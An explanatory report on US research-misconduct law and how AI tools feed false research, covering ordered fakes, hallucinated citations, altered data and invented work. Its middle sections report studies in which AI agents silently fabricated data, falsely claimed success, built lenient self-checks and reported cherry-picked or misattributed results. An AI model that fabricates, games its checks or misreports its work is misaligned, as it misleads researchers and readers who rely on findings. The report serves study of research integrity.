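# Who Is Responsible When AI Assistance Contributes to Research Fraud

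## How research misconduct is defined, investigated and punished

Research misconduct is serious dishonesty in research: inventing data, distorting results, or passing off other people's work as one's own. Universities, funders and journals wrote their rules against it with human researchers in mind. Many researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, including chatbots to draft text and find references, image generators to make figures, and AI agents to carry out tasks with many steps, such as a data analysis, with little supervision. These tools sometimes make up data or cite papers that do not exist. As a result, false findings can be published even though nobody meant to deceive, and it is hard to say whether the researcher who ran the tool, the co-authors, the university or the company that sold the tool is at fault.

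Those disputes take place within a system that predates AI tools. The system is easiest to see in the United States, where one regulation governs research that federal health agencies fund and a federal office publishes its findings.

### What counts as misconduct

Any university that applies for money from the US Public Health Service must follow a regulation known as 42 CFR Part 93. The Public Health Service is a group of agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. HHS revised the regulation in 2024. The new text, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations universities receive on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the university and the accused both choose the new one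 in writing.

The HHS regulation defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. HHS does not count self-plagiarism, authorship disputes, or the stock phrases that many papers use to describe a common method as plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

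The research record includes laboratory notebooks, grant proposals, progress reports and manuscripts, so a false result can count as misconduct without appearing in a journal. In March 2026, HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026) described the case of Chen-Yeh Ke, a former postdoctoral fellow at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. In a manuscript, Ke had duplicated, flipped and relabelled images of cells so that a single picture stood for several different experiments. The manuscript was never submitted to a journal, but two progress reports to NIH included results from it, and the finding covers all three documents.

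### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a postdoc, a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate, has data on 200 patients and asks an AI agent to clean and analyse them. The outcome is missing for 40 patients, and the agent fills the gaps with made-up values. Its log, the running record of its steps, shows that it invented them, but its final summary does not mention them. The postdoc writes a paper reporting 200 patients with complete data. The supervisor signs, and the published paper cites an NIH grant, which brings it under Part 93.

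One outcome in five is therefore made up, and two people have vouched for a false statement. It is unclear whether the postdoc ever opened the log.

### What a finding requires

HHS requires three things for a finding of research misconduct, so made-up numbers in a paper are not enough by themselves.

The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. For HHS, these practices include its own regulation, the requirements of funding agencies, and the professional codes and norms that researchers commonly accept. Reporting invented outcomes as observed plainly departs from them. Whether accepted practice also includes reading an AI agent's log is a newer question, and much may depend on the answer.

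The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness, the least serious of the three, means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Ordinary carelessness does not meet this standard.

Finally, the evidence must show that the misconduct more likely than not happened. This standard, called a preponderance of the evidence, is far easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The university or HHS bears the burden of proof. The accused, whom the regulation calls the respondent, must prove any affirmative defence to the same standard, but the people deciding the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. If a respondent knowingly destroys records of the questioned research after learning of the allegation, that is itself evidence of misconduct, and so is refusing to hand over records that the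 respondent claims to have.

The same test applies outside medicine. The University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity*, a typical campus policy, cites Part 93 and the rules of the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department as its basis.

### One allegation, step by step

Suppose a colleague finds the agent's log and writes to the university. Under Part 93, the university has primary responsibility for dealing with the allegation, even though the money came from NIH. Its research integrity officer starts with an assessment, a quick check of readily accessible information to decide whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, concerns research with Public Health Service support, and is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. The invented case clearly meets all three criteria. The officer must then secure the data, the drafts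 and the log, if possible by the time the postdoc learns of the allegation.

The university then conducts an inquiry, which it should finish within 90 days. Its only purpose is to decide whether the allegation may have substance and so deserves a full investigation. The regulation forbids any finding at this stage, including one about state of mind. The inquiry report must note any signs of honest error, and the postdoc may comment on the report.

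If the inquiry finds that an investigation is warranted, the university has 30 days to begin one and to send the inquiry report to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS body that oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. To decide whether the postdoc committed misconduct, investigators interview the postdoc, the person who complained and anyone else with relevant information, and they record and transcribe every interview. The postdoc may not sit in on the witnesses' interviews but receives the transcripts, and later has 30 days to respond to the draft investigation report. The university must complete the whole investigation within 180 days or ask ORI for more time.

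Investigators must also consider whether other researchers, including the supervisor, share the responsibility. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI)'s *Guidance on Respondents* (2026) confirms that a university can add a respondent at any stage without opening a new inquiry. The guidance explains how ORI reads the regulation but does not bind universities. The university must notify the added respondent and give them a chance to respond. One committee can investigate both people, but it must write a separate report on each, so the university could clear the supervisor and find against the postdoc, or the reverse. Anyone it clears may ask for help restoring their reputation.

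For each allegation it upholds, the committee reports who committed the misconduct, which kind it was, whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and whether any publication needs correction. A senior official, who cannot be the integrity officer, then makes the university's decision. The university can close a case early if the person confesses, but it must notify ORI first, and ORI may approve the closure or direct the university to finish its proceeding. The postdoc would have to sign a statement that specifies the false material and admits every element of a finding, and the university would have to explain to ORI how it knew that the confession covered everything.

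Universities may also hold their staff to stricter standards than the federal one. A university that concludes the postdoc was careless but not reckless can still discipline them under its own rules.

### Federal review and penalties

ORI receives the complete record and checks whether the university acted fairly and thoroughly. It can then close the case, settle it or make a finding of its own, and it seldom does the last. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and, for the previous year, Mondaq's *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report* give these figures:

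| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations that ORI received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases that ORI opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closures before an investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closures after an investigation: no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| Closures after an investigation: university found misconduct, ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| Closures after an investigation: ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

When ORI declines to pursue a case, it has judged that a separate federal finding is unwarranted or that the university's own sanctions are sufficient. The university's finding still stands. For most researchers whom a university finds guilty, the university's judgment is therefore the one that matters, and the published federal cases are a small and unrepresentative sample of university decisions.

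When ORI finds misconduct, it sends the respondent a charge letter with proposed penalties. These can include a reprimand, supervision of the person's research, a ban on advising the Public Health Service, or the termination of a grant. ORI weighs, among other things, whether the conduct was reckless or deliberate, whether it formed a pattern, and whether the respondent accepts responsibility or blames others. The respondent has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who rules on disputes within the department. Under the 2024 text, the judge reviews only the written record, which neither side can add to on appeal, and decides whether ORI's findings are reasonable and free of material error. A postdoc who wants to rely on something in the agent's log or instructions therefore has to get it into the record while the university or ORI is still compiling it.

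Ke did not appeal. For three years from February 2026, Ke may take part in Public Health Service research only under a plan that ORI has approved. Two or more senior researchers who are not Ke's supervisors or collaborators must review Ke's primary data every quarter, check manuscripts and grant applications against those data in advance, and report to ORI every six months.

Debarment, which bars a person from federal grants and contracts, is a heavier sanction and follows a separate track. A different HHS official imposes it under government-wide rules. A second notice, HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026), published in May, describes a case that involved both tracks, against Ariel Fernández, a former engineering professor at Rice University. Rice investigated, and ORI, after its own review, found that Fernández had fabricated or falsified the synthesis of six chemical compounds,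 along with images and assay results, in 12 papers dating from 2005 to 2009 and in several grant applications and manuscripts. Fernández contested the findings. A judge ruled for HHS in May 2025 without a hearing, and in March 2026 the debarring official excluded Fernández for 15 years. Fernández still disputes the outcome and, in an interview with Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, accused the judge of dismissing exculpatory evidence and ORI of reviving the case after a 2021 paper that argued for a laboratory origin of the COVID-19 virus.

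### What journals do

Neither the university nor ORI can withdraw a paper from a journal; the journal's editors have to do that. In the Fernández case, ORI said it would notify the journals that 11 papers needed retraction or correction. Editors leave most of the investigating to universities. *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2017), from the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), explains that editors usually lack access to all the evidence and that journals do not have the means to run investigations. Editors therefore tend to wait for the university, though they may act alone when they have clear evidence, as they often do with plagiarism.

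The University of Maryland recently followed that pattern when its internal investigation found duplicated images and other problems in four neural tube studies. The journals' retraction notices cite the investigation, according to The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026). Corrections can come long after the accusations. Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026) reported that Eliezer Masliah, a former senior neuroscientist at NIH, had 32 retractions by November 2026, 15 of them that year, as journals kept working through his papers after findings of misconduct.

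A retraction corrects the literature without ruling on whether the authors are to blame. MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record* quotes the definition used by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance most large journal publishers follow. It describes retraction as a mechanism for correcting the literature and alerting readers to articles whose findings they cannot rely on. MDPI adds that retractions should not be seen "as a method to punish authors". COPE has since revised its retraction guidelines, partly because of complaints about delay, and now asks journals to publish notices as soon as possible, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Part 93 also allows early action. A university must keep the respondent's name confidential during a proceeding, but it may share the name with editors who need to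 know, and it may acknowledge at any time that published data are unreliable. The journal in the invented case could therefore retract the paper because 40 outcomes are made up, before anyone has decided whether the postdoc was to blame.

### Accountability, culpability and liability

The word "responsible" can mean accountable, culpable or liable. Accountability is the duty to explain a work and to correct it if it is wrong. Culpability is blame for a wrong, and a misconduct finding is a finding of culpability. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. One person can bear all three, but they often fall on different people.

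The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by false statements. According to the Justice Department's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that its researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had not exercised sufficient oversight. The announcement does not name the supervisor or any other researcher who worked on the papers. No court ruled on the claims, and the department states that there was "no determination of liability".

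Retraction Watch obtained the 2010 settlement in which Rice paid Fernández, the professor, $240,000 and waived all its claims. The settlement did not prevent a federal finding of culpability 15 years later.

In *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018), quoted in the law-firm client alert *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, an administrative law judge used "liable" to mean culpable. The judge wrote that a lead investigator or author "may be found liable for the research misconduct" merely for recklessly permitting false material into the work. Under this ruling, supervisors can be culpable without having made anything up themselves.

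In the invented case, the postdoc and the supervisor are both accountable for the paper, and both should help to correct it even if neither is culpable. Whether either is culpable depends on what that person knew about the risk. The university could have to repay grant money even though it neither ran the analysis nor wrote the paper, because HHS can seek to recover money spent on work involving misconduct and NIH makes most of its grants to institutions.

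## How AI tools contribute to false research

An AI tool can help put a false result into print in four ways, which differ mainly in what the researcher knows.

| Route | What the tool does | What the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered fake | Makes or alters material on request | The material is false |
| Unchecked error | Makes something up in reply to an honest request | Tools make such mistakes, perhaps, but not that this is one |
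| Altered data | Fills in, drops or changes values in the researcher's own data | Nothing about the change, without opening the files or the log |
| Invented work | Reports experiments or results that it never produced | Only what the agent's report states |

A case can move from one row to another. In the invented case, the agent altered the postdoc's data. If the postdoc then read the log and submitted the paper anyway, the postdoc knew as much as someone who had asked a chatbot for the 40 values.

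### Ordered fakes

Forging a laboratory image used to take some skill with editing software, and it often left traces. Ke, the former Mount Sinai postdoc, had reused one picture for several experiments, which a careful reader can spot. An image generator makes a new picture from a text prompt, so there is no duplicate to find.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could recognise images forged with AI. They took 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, whose dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains, and the others were photographs of tumours from transplanted cells. In April 2026 they gave each image to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and asked in ordinary language for changes that would alter the study's conclusion, such as reversing the trend in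 a protein while keeping the background. A successful forgery took five to ten attempts on average.

The team then showed the genuine and altered images to 24 researchers, all active peer reviewers with doctorates and more than five years' experience. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. They labeled 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the genuine images as fake. Luo and colleagues tested only two kinds of image and discarded the failed forgeries, so their figures do not show how often a single attempt would succeed, although a forger would also discard the failures.

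Detection software did better, but not well enough to support an accusation. Given one forged and one genuine image, the best of the three commercial tools would rate the forgery as more suspicious about 79% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) reports an earlier test in which one free detector caught 46 of 48 AI-made blots but also flagged 22 of 48 genuine ones. Another wrongly flagged only 6 genuine blots but missed 39 of the fakes.

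Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts and sell them to people who need publications. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack et al., 2025) describes mills that use AI to produce papers at scale for students, scientists and physicians under career pressure. Because nobody knew how many such papers existed, the researchers devised simple warning signs and tested them on a sample of 17,120 publications.

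Paper-mill articles spread beyond obscure journals into systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies to reach a conclusion. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found that 17 of 299 systematic reviews in the life sciences cited paper-mill articles three or more times. One of those 17 reviews was cited in a January 2023 US federal rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attack. Paper mills existed before chatbots, and these articles may not have involved AI, which mainly makes the same business cheaper to run.

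A case from China in June 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether someone asked an AI tool for a fake. According to Global Times' *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (2026), the *Journal of Membrane Science* received a complaint about possible fabrication or manipulation of figures in a paper it had published in May, and about whether the paper's disclosure of AI use met the journal's rules. The media reported that the paper carried the watermark of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The journal and Lanzhou University, where the first author works, both opened investigations, and the paper was still online on 28 June.

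A chatbot's watermark on a figure is good evidence that the chatbot made or edited it. The watermark does not show whether the figure presents measurements that nobody took, which would be an invented result, or only illustrates a process.

### Unchecked errors

Hallucinated references, which are AI-generated citations to works that do not exist, are the best-measured part of the problem. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, so researchers can count these references across millions of papers.

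*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of hallucinated references. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central. The first three hold mainly preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, while PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. The team searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles never match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots spread as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

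By August 2025, the excess of hallucinated references was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the estimate to the end of the year gives about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 in these four collections alone. Most affected papers contain only a few, which suggests that ordinary authors are accepting a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had about 62% fewer previous papers than comparable authors.

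Journals catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit in *The Lancet*, covering 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, reported that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

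The two audits agree on the trend but differ widely on the amount. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 8,140 hallucinated references a month in PubMed Central by August 2025, roughly twice what the *Lancet* team found there in three years. Much of the gap probably comes from method. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a digital identifier, such as a DOI, so it missed invented references without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier led to a different paper and the title appeared in no database. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

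Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither audit proves that AI produced any particular reference. The *Lancet* team lists paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. It found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Some of these references may therefore come from fake papers written to order.

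Counts from conferences, where researchers can check papers by hand, point the same way:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the latest of these meetings.
- The organisers of ACL 2026, the next in one of those series, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that they had already accepted, according to Badalova and Mayr.
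- At one computing-education conference, the number of confirmed cases rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). Its count includes only references with verifiably false details.

The tools have improved unevenly. In a 2023 test that is still widely cited, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten later models for references in four fields, without web search, and checked 69,557 of them. The share Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, because a follow-up check of 75 references counted as hallucinated found that 8 were real. Many of the ten models were small, cheap versions, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. None of the models gave references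 when Naser asked the same questions without requesting any.

Web search reduces fabricated citations but does not eliminate them. Models with access to real search results still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Checking only that a reference has a working DOI can also miss fabrications. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those led to unrelated papers.

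Automatic reference checkers help only as a first pass. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which they knew to be faulty. The most sensitive checker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so a person still has to look up whatever it flags.

These errors also harm people other than the authors. After an editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* found that an article had falsely cited six scholars, the journal retracted the article and the editor wrote to the scholars, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such citations go undetected.

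Research authorities have begun to treat AI-invented references as possible misconduct, and Nordic boards have already ruled on some cases. In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff posted a list of AI uses that could amount to misconduct, including generating data and claiming to have obtained it another way. The list also includes presenting non-existent references "overtly as real", which the post describes as possible data fabrication, with a link to "this 2026 paper". The link is probably to Resnik and Hosseini's *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), which came out in March and makes this argument. Resnik also works at NIH. The paper's claim is narrower than the post's. It covers only references that serve as data, as in a systematic review, and only researchers who did not check the tool's output. Its examples include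 an article in which 19 of 29 references were invented and another in which 12 of 14 were.

### Altered data

References are public, but a dataset is usually stored on the researcher's own computer, so changes to it are much harder to count. The closest evidence comes from tests designed to catch AI models misbehaving.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly because something essential was missing or forbidden. Each model could run code, write a report, or stop and explain why the task was impossible. Human annotators checked the results against criteria set in advance.

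All seven models made up data in the three tasks where the data file was empty. In one run, Claude opened a file of machine readings that had column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule. The same ability would help someone who wanted to fake a plausible dataset.

Some models disclosed that they had made up data and others did not. This difference matters because filling gaps in data is a normal statistical technique if the researcher discloses it and uses a sound method. The agent in the hypothetical case went wrong by not mentioning in its summary that it had made up values. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to complete the task from their prompt, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data just as often, but they were more likely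 to disclose it.

Other changes were subtler. Gemini noted in its code that a shop's advertising budget depended on its earlier sales, which makes it hard to tell whether advertising raises sales. It then used a simpler method that did not correct for this and reported a return of about 1,099%. Kimi, a Chinese model, found a jump in flame-speed measurements that did not fit the expected physical pattern. It split the data at the jump and presented the two halves as separate kinds of combustion, without considering that the jump might be a measurement error. A user who read only the reports would have missed both decisions.

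The annotators found outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%). The paper's headline figure of 34.2% also counts reports that were merely flawed. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary research, because every task was designed as a trap. Real datasets are seldom empty, though they often have gaps.

### Invented work

Some researchers now hand an AI agent an entire project and get back a finished paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such papers match the work behind them. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents attempted each one, with ample computing power, no time limit and up to five rounds of revision. Their initial instructions required every number in the paper to trace back to a recorded result.

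Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. 90 did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 of the attempts and found that in 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. One agent planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

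A paper failed if it failed any one criterion. The grader was GPT-6-Astra, the same model that ranked first. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, a rival company's model, which passed 12 where GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Both models rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so the ranking of the companies looks more reliable than the exact failure rate.

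Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked whether the false numbers were invented. They examined 211 results from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from the agent's own files attached to the wrong result. For example, one paper presented a standard deviation, which measures spread, as an error score, and another gave the new method a score that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. The other 6 had no source in the files, though the agent may have calculated them without saving them. In its original verdicts, the judge almost never found signs of deliberate cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

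A reader who relies on the new method's score is misled whether the agent made the number up or copied it from the wrong row. But the usual safeguard, searching the files for the number, would miss the copying error because the number is in the files.

AI agents sometimes falsely claim success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Agents can also mislead by selecting their best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

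### The same falsehood by four routes

The hypothetical paper reports 200 observed outcomes, 40 of them false. In the example, an agent filled the gaps while cleaning the file, but three other routes could have produced the same paper. The postdoc could have asked a chatbot for 40 plausible values, pasted in a chatbot's inaccurate summary of the data, or sent an agent to retrieve the missing outcomes from hospital records and received a report of a search that never took place. A doctor who relies on the paper would be equally misled in all four cases, but only asking for plausible values is fraud in the ordinary sense, because only then does somebody set out to deceive.

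The published paper would not show which of these happened. The evidence is in the prompts, logs and intermediate files, which journals seldom receive and researchers may not keep.

The routes also differ in how easily an honest researcher could have caught the falsehood. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two. Finding a misplaced standard deviation in an agent's files may take hours, and a conscientious researcher could still miss it. So a failure to check is weaker evidence of indifference when an agent has garbled its results than when a chatbot has made up a citation. The 40 invented values would have been relatively easy to catch, because the agent had recorded in its log that it made them up.

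## When AI-generated content counts as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism

US regulations contain no separate offence of AI misconduct. The White House science office set the federal definitions of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in 2000, and when HHS explained its 2024 revision, it mentioned AI as a way to detect falsified images. On 14 August 2026, ORI released guidance for universities on misconduct cases that involve generative AI, which produces text, images or data. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, ORI left the legal standard unchanged and applied the existing definitions to the new tools. Investigators therefore have to decide whether AI-generated material fits one of the three definitions. If it fits none of them, accepted practices and the researcher's state of mind do not matter.

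### Fabrication

Using an AI tool to generate data is not always fabrication. Researchers make artificial data to test statistical methods or to avoid sharing patients' records, and a paper that labels such data as artificial does not mislead readers. Presenting the data as measurements is fabrication, as NIH and ORI staff described it in their May 2026 post.

Under ORI's August guidance, as summarised in the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, generating or processing data with AI without disclosing it may also be evidence of fabrication or falsification, as may describing the AI's role inaccurately. Failing to disclose AI use can mislead because readers of a clinical paper normally assume that somebody observed the outcomes. But it does not by itself prove either offence. For example, a researcher who had an AI tool correct the date formats in a spreadsheet and forgot to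 mention it has not put any false values into the record.

In the hypothetical case, the agent made up the data and the postdoc reported them. Fabrication under Part 93 involves both steps, so the postdoc might argue that nobody committed the whole offence. That argument is weak because Part 93's definition of recklessness expressly covers people who report results, and this wording would serve little purpose if only whoever made up the data could be culpable. The Kreipke ruling on reckless lead authors also counts against it.

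When an AI agent attaches a real value to the wrong result, the error fits falsification better than fabrication, because the agent did not invent the value. Most of the unsupported results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced were of this kind. The distinction rarely decides a case. ORI found that Fernández, the former Rice professor, had "fabricated or falsified" chemical syntheses, without needing to decide which.

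### Hallucinated references

A hallucinated reference is made up and presented as real in a paper, but Part 93 defines fabrication as making up "data or results", and a reference is usually neither.

ORI took part in two differing statements on this question in 2026. In the May post, NIH and ORI staff listed such references as possible data fabrication, without limiting this to particular types of paper. In August, according to the University of Arizona, ORI held that a fabricated reference may not meet the definition. Fabricated references can be the subject of a misconduct allegation when references are the paper's data, as in a literature review. In any other paper, they may still violate a funder's or journal's policy.

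The statements are compatible if "could" in the May post meant "in some papers", which is all Resnik and Hosseini claim. The August text is later and more formal, so a university would do better to rely on it.

The narrower claim depends on what counts as data, which federal misconduct regulations do not define. Resnik and Hosseini therefore borrowed a definition from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets accounting rules for federal grants. It covers recorded facts "commonly accepted in the scientific community as necessary to validate research findings". Most references do not meet this definition because they credit earlier authors, give background or justify a method, and the paper's findings do not depend on them.

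Resnik and Hosseini see two exceptions. One is a review article, which reaches its findings by collecting and analysing other papers. If a review of 100 articles on a drug reports that five describe a particular side effect, and none of the five exists, the false references have produced the finding. The other is bibliometric research, which measures patterns in publications. A study of how fast the average number of authors per paper is growing would give a wrong answer if some of the papers were hallucinated.

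They rule out plagiarism because an author who cites a non-existent work gives false credit but takes nothing from anyone. They also rule out falsification because the tool makes up a reference rather than changing an existing one.

Resnik and Hosseini once believed that hallucinated references were never misconduct. They now think some can be, and they expect resistance. One objection is that this stretches the definition of misconduct beyond what its drafters intended. They concede that the drafters probably did not have AI citations in mind, but argue that they are applying an existing rule to a new situation. Another objection is that universities could face an overwhelming number of allegations. They reply that most hallucinated references do not serve as data and that nobody is asking universities to audit old papers.

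Their supporting definitions are less clear-cut than they suggest. They also cite a European Union definition of research data, which covers documents "other than scientific publications". Read literally, that would exclude the papers that a review analyses. A defender could answer that the review's data are its list of included studies and the figures taken from them, which are not publications. That seems sound, but it shows that a reference becomes data only when the researcher uses it as data.

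The type of article does not settle whether a fabricated reference counts as fabricated data. A systematic review lists the studies it includes, and an invented study on that list is clearly invented data. A narrative review, in which an expert surveys a field without a fixed search method, has no such list, but its conclusions still depend on the papers it cites. Even in a systematic review, a false reference in the opening paragraph may be only background. A committee would therefore have to check which findings each reference supported. It may need to do this often, since the *Lancet* audit found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

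Resnik and Hosseini's test can also produce odd results. In one of the worst examples they give, 12 of the 14 references in a perspective piece were hallucinated. Perspective pieces argue for a view and usually report no findings of their own, so it is hard to see which findings the references would validate. The piece might therefore not count as fabrication, while a review with five invented studies among 100 would, even though many readers would think the perspective piece was worse.

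A reference usually supports a claim, so an invented reference can bring an invented finding with it. If a paper states that a 2021 trial found that a drug halved relapses, and the trial never took place, both the citation and the result are made up. Part 93's definition of fabrication covers making up "data or results" and does not limit these to the researcher's own. *Fabricated citations*, the *Lancet* audit by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), offers some support for this wider reading. It argues that an author who cites a work implicitly tells readers that the work exists and supports the claim. On that reading, an invented finding from a non-existent study could be fabrication in any kind of paper.

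The wider reading would be hard to limit, because authors often misreport real papers as well. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously. In their example, citing a 1998 ethics book that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn never wrote is a hallucinated citation, while citing his real 1962 book for a claim about ethics that it does not contain is poor scholarship, which they do not count as misconduct. Both mislead the reader about what Kuhn thought. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations to real work are the "bigger and more important problem", because they are hard to detect.

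ORI's line is therefore a sound reading of the text, though it matches the harm poorly. Journals can draw a different one. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argue that a paper with any hallucinated reference should be retracted, since authors are responsible for all of its content. Resnik would make retraction depend on the role the citation plays. Topaz agrees, and prefers correction where one or two incidental references are false. That describes 91% of the affected papers in the audit, and Topaz thinks many of these references are probably honest mistakes. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct. Its head of publication ethics, Renee Hoch, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred.

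### Falsification

AI tools routinely change data by cleaning spreadsheets, removing outliers and sharpening images. Most of these changes are legitimate. A change becomes falsification only if it causes the research record to misrepresent the research.

NIH and ORI staff listed altering images with AI "without full disclosure" as possible falsification, and they advised researchers to disclose any image-editing process. But an undisclosed edit is not always falsification. If an AI tool removes a speck of dust from the edge of a western blot, no finding changes, but if it removes a faint band, an experiment that detected a little protein appears to have detected none.

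Software can alter images without the researcher asking it to. According to the University of Arizona, ORI gives the example of smartphone cameras, which may do this. Phone software commonly smooths out noise and sharpens edges, so it could remove a faint band that looks like noise. A researcher who photographs a blot with a phone may never see an unprocessed version.

The definition contains no exception for automatic changes. The University of Arizona reads the guidance to mean that if a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher must prove that it was an honest error. This reading makes the offence broad, so whether a researcher is careless or culpable depends on their state of mind. It would presumably also cover microscopes and scanners with built-in AI enhancement, which many laboratories use every day.

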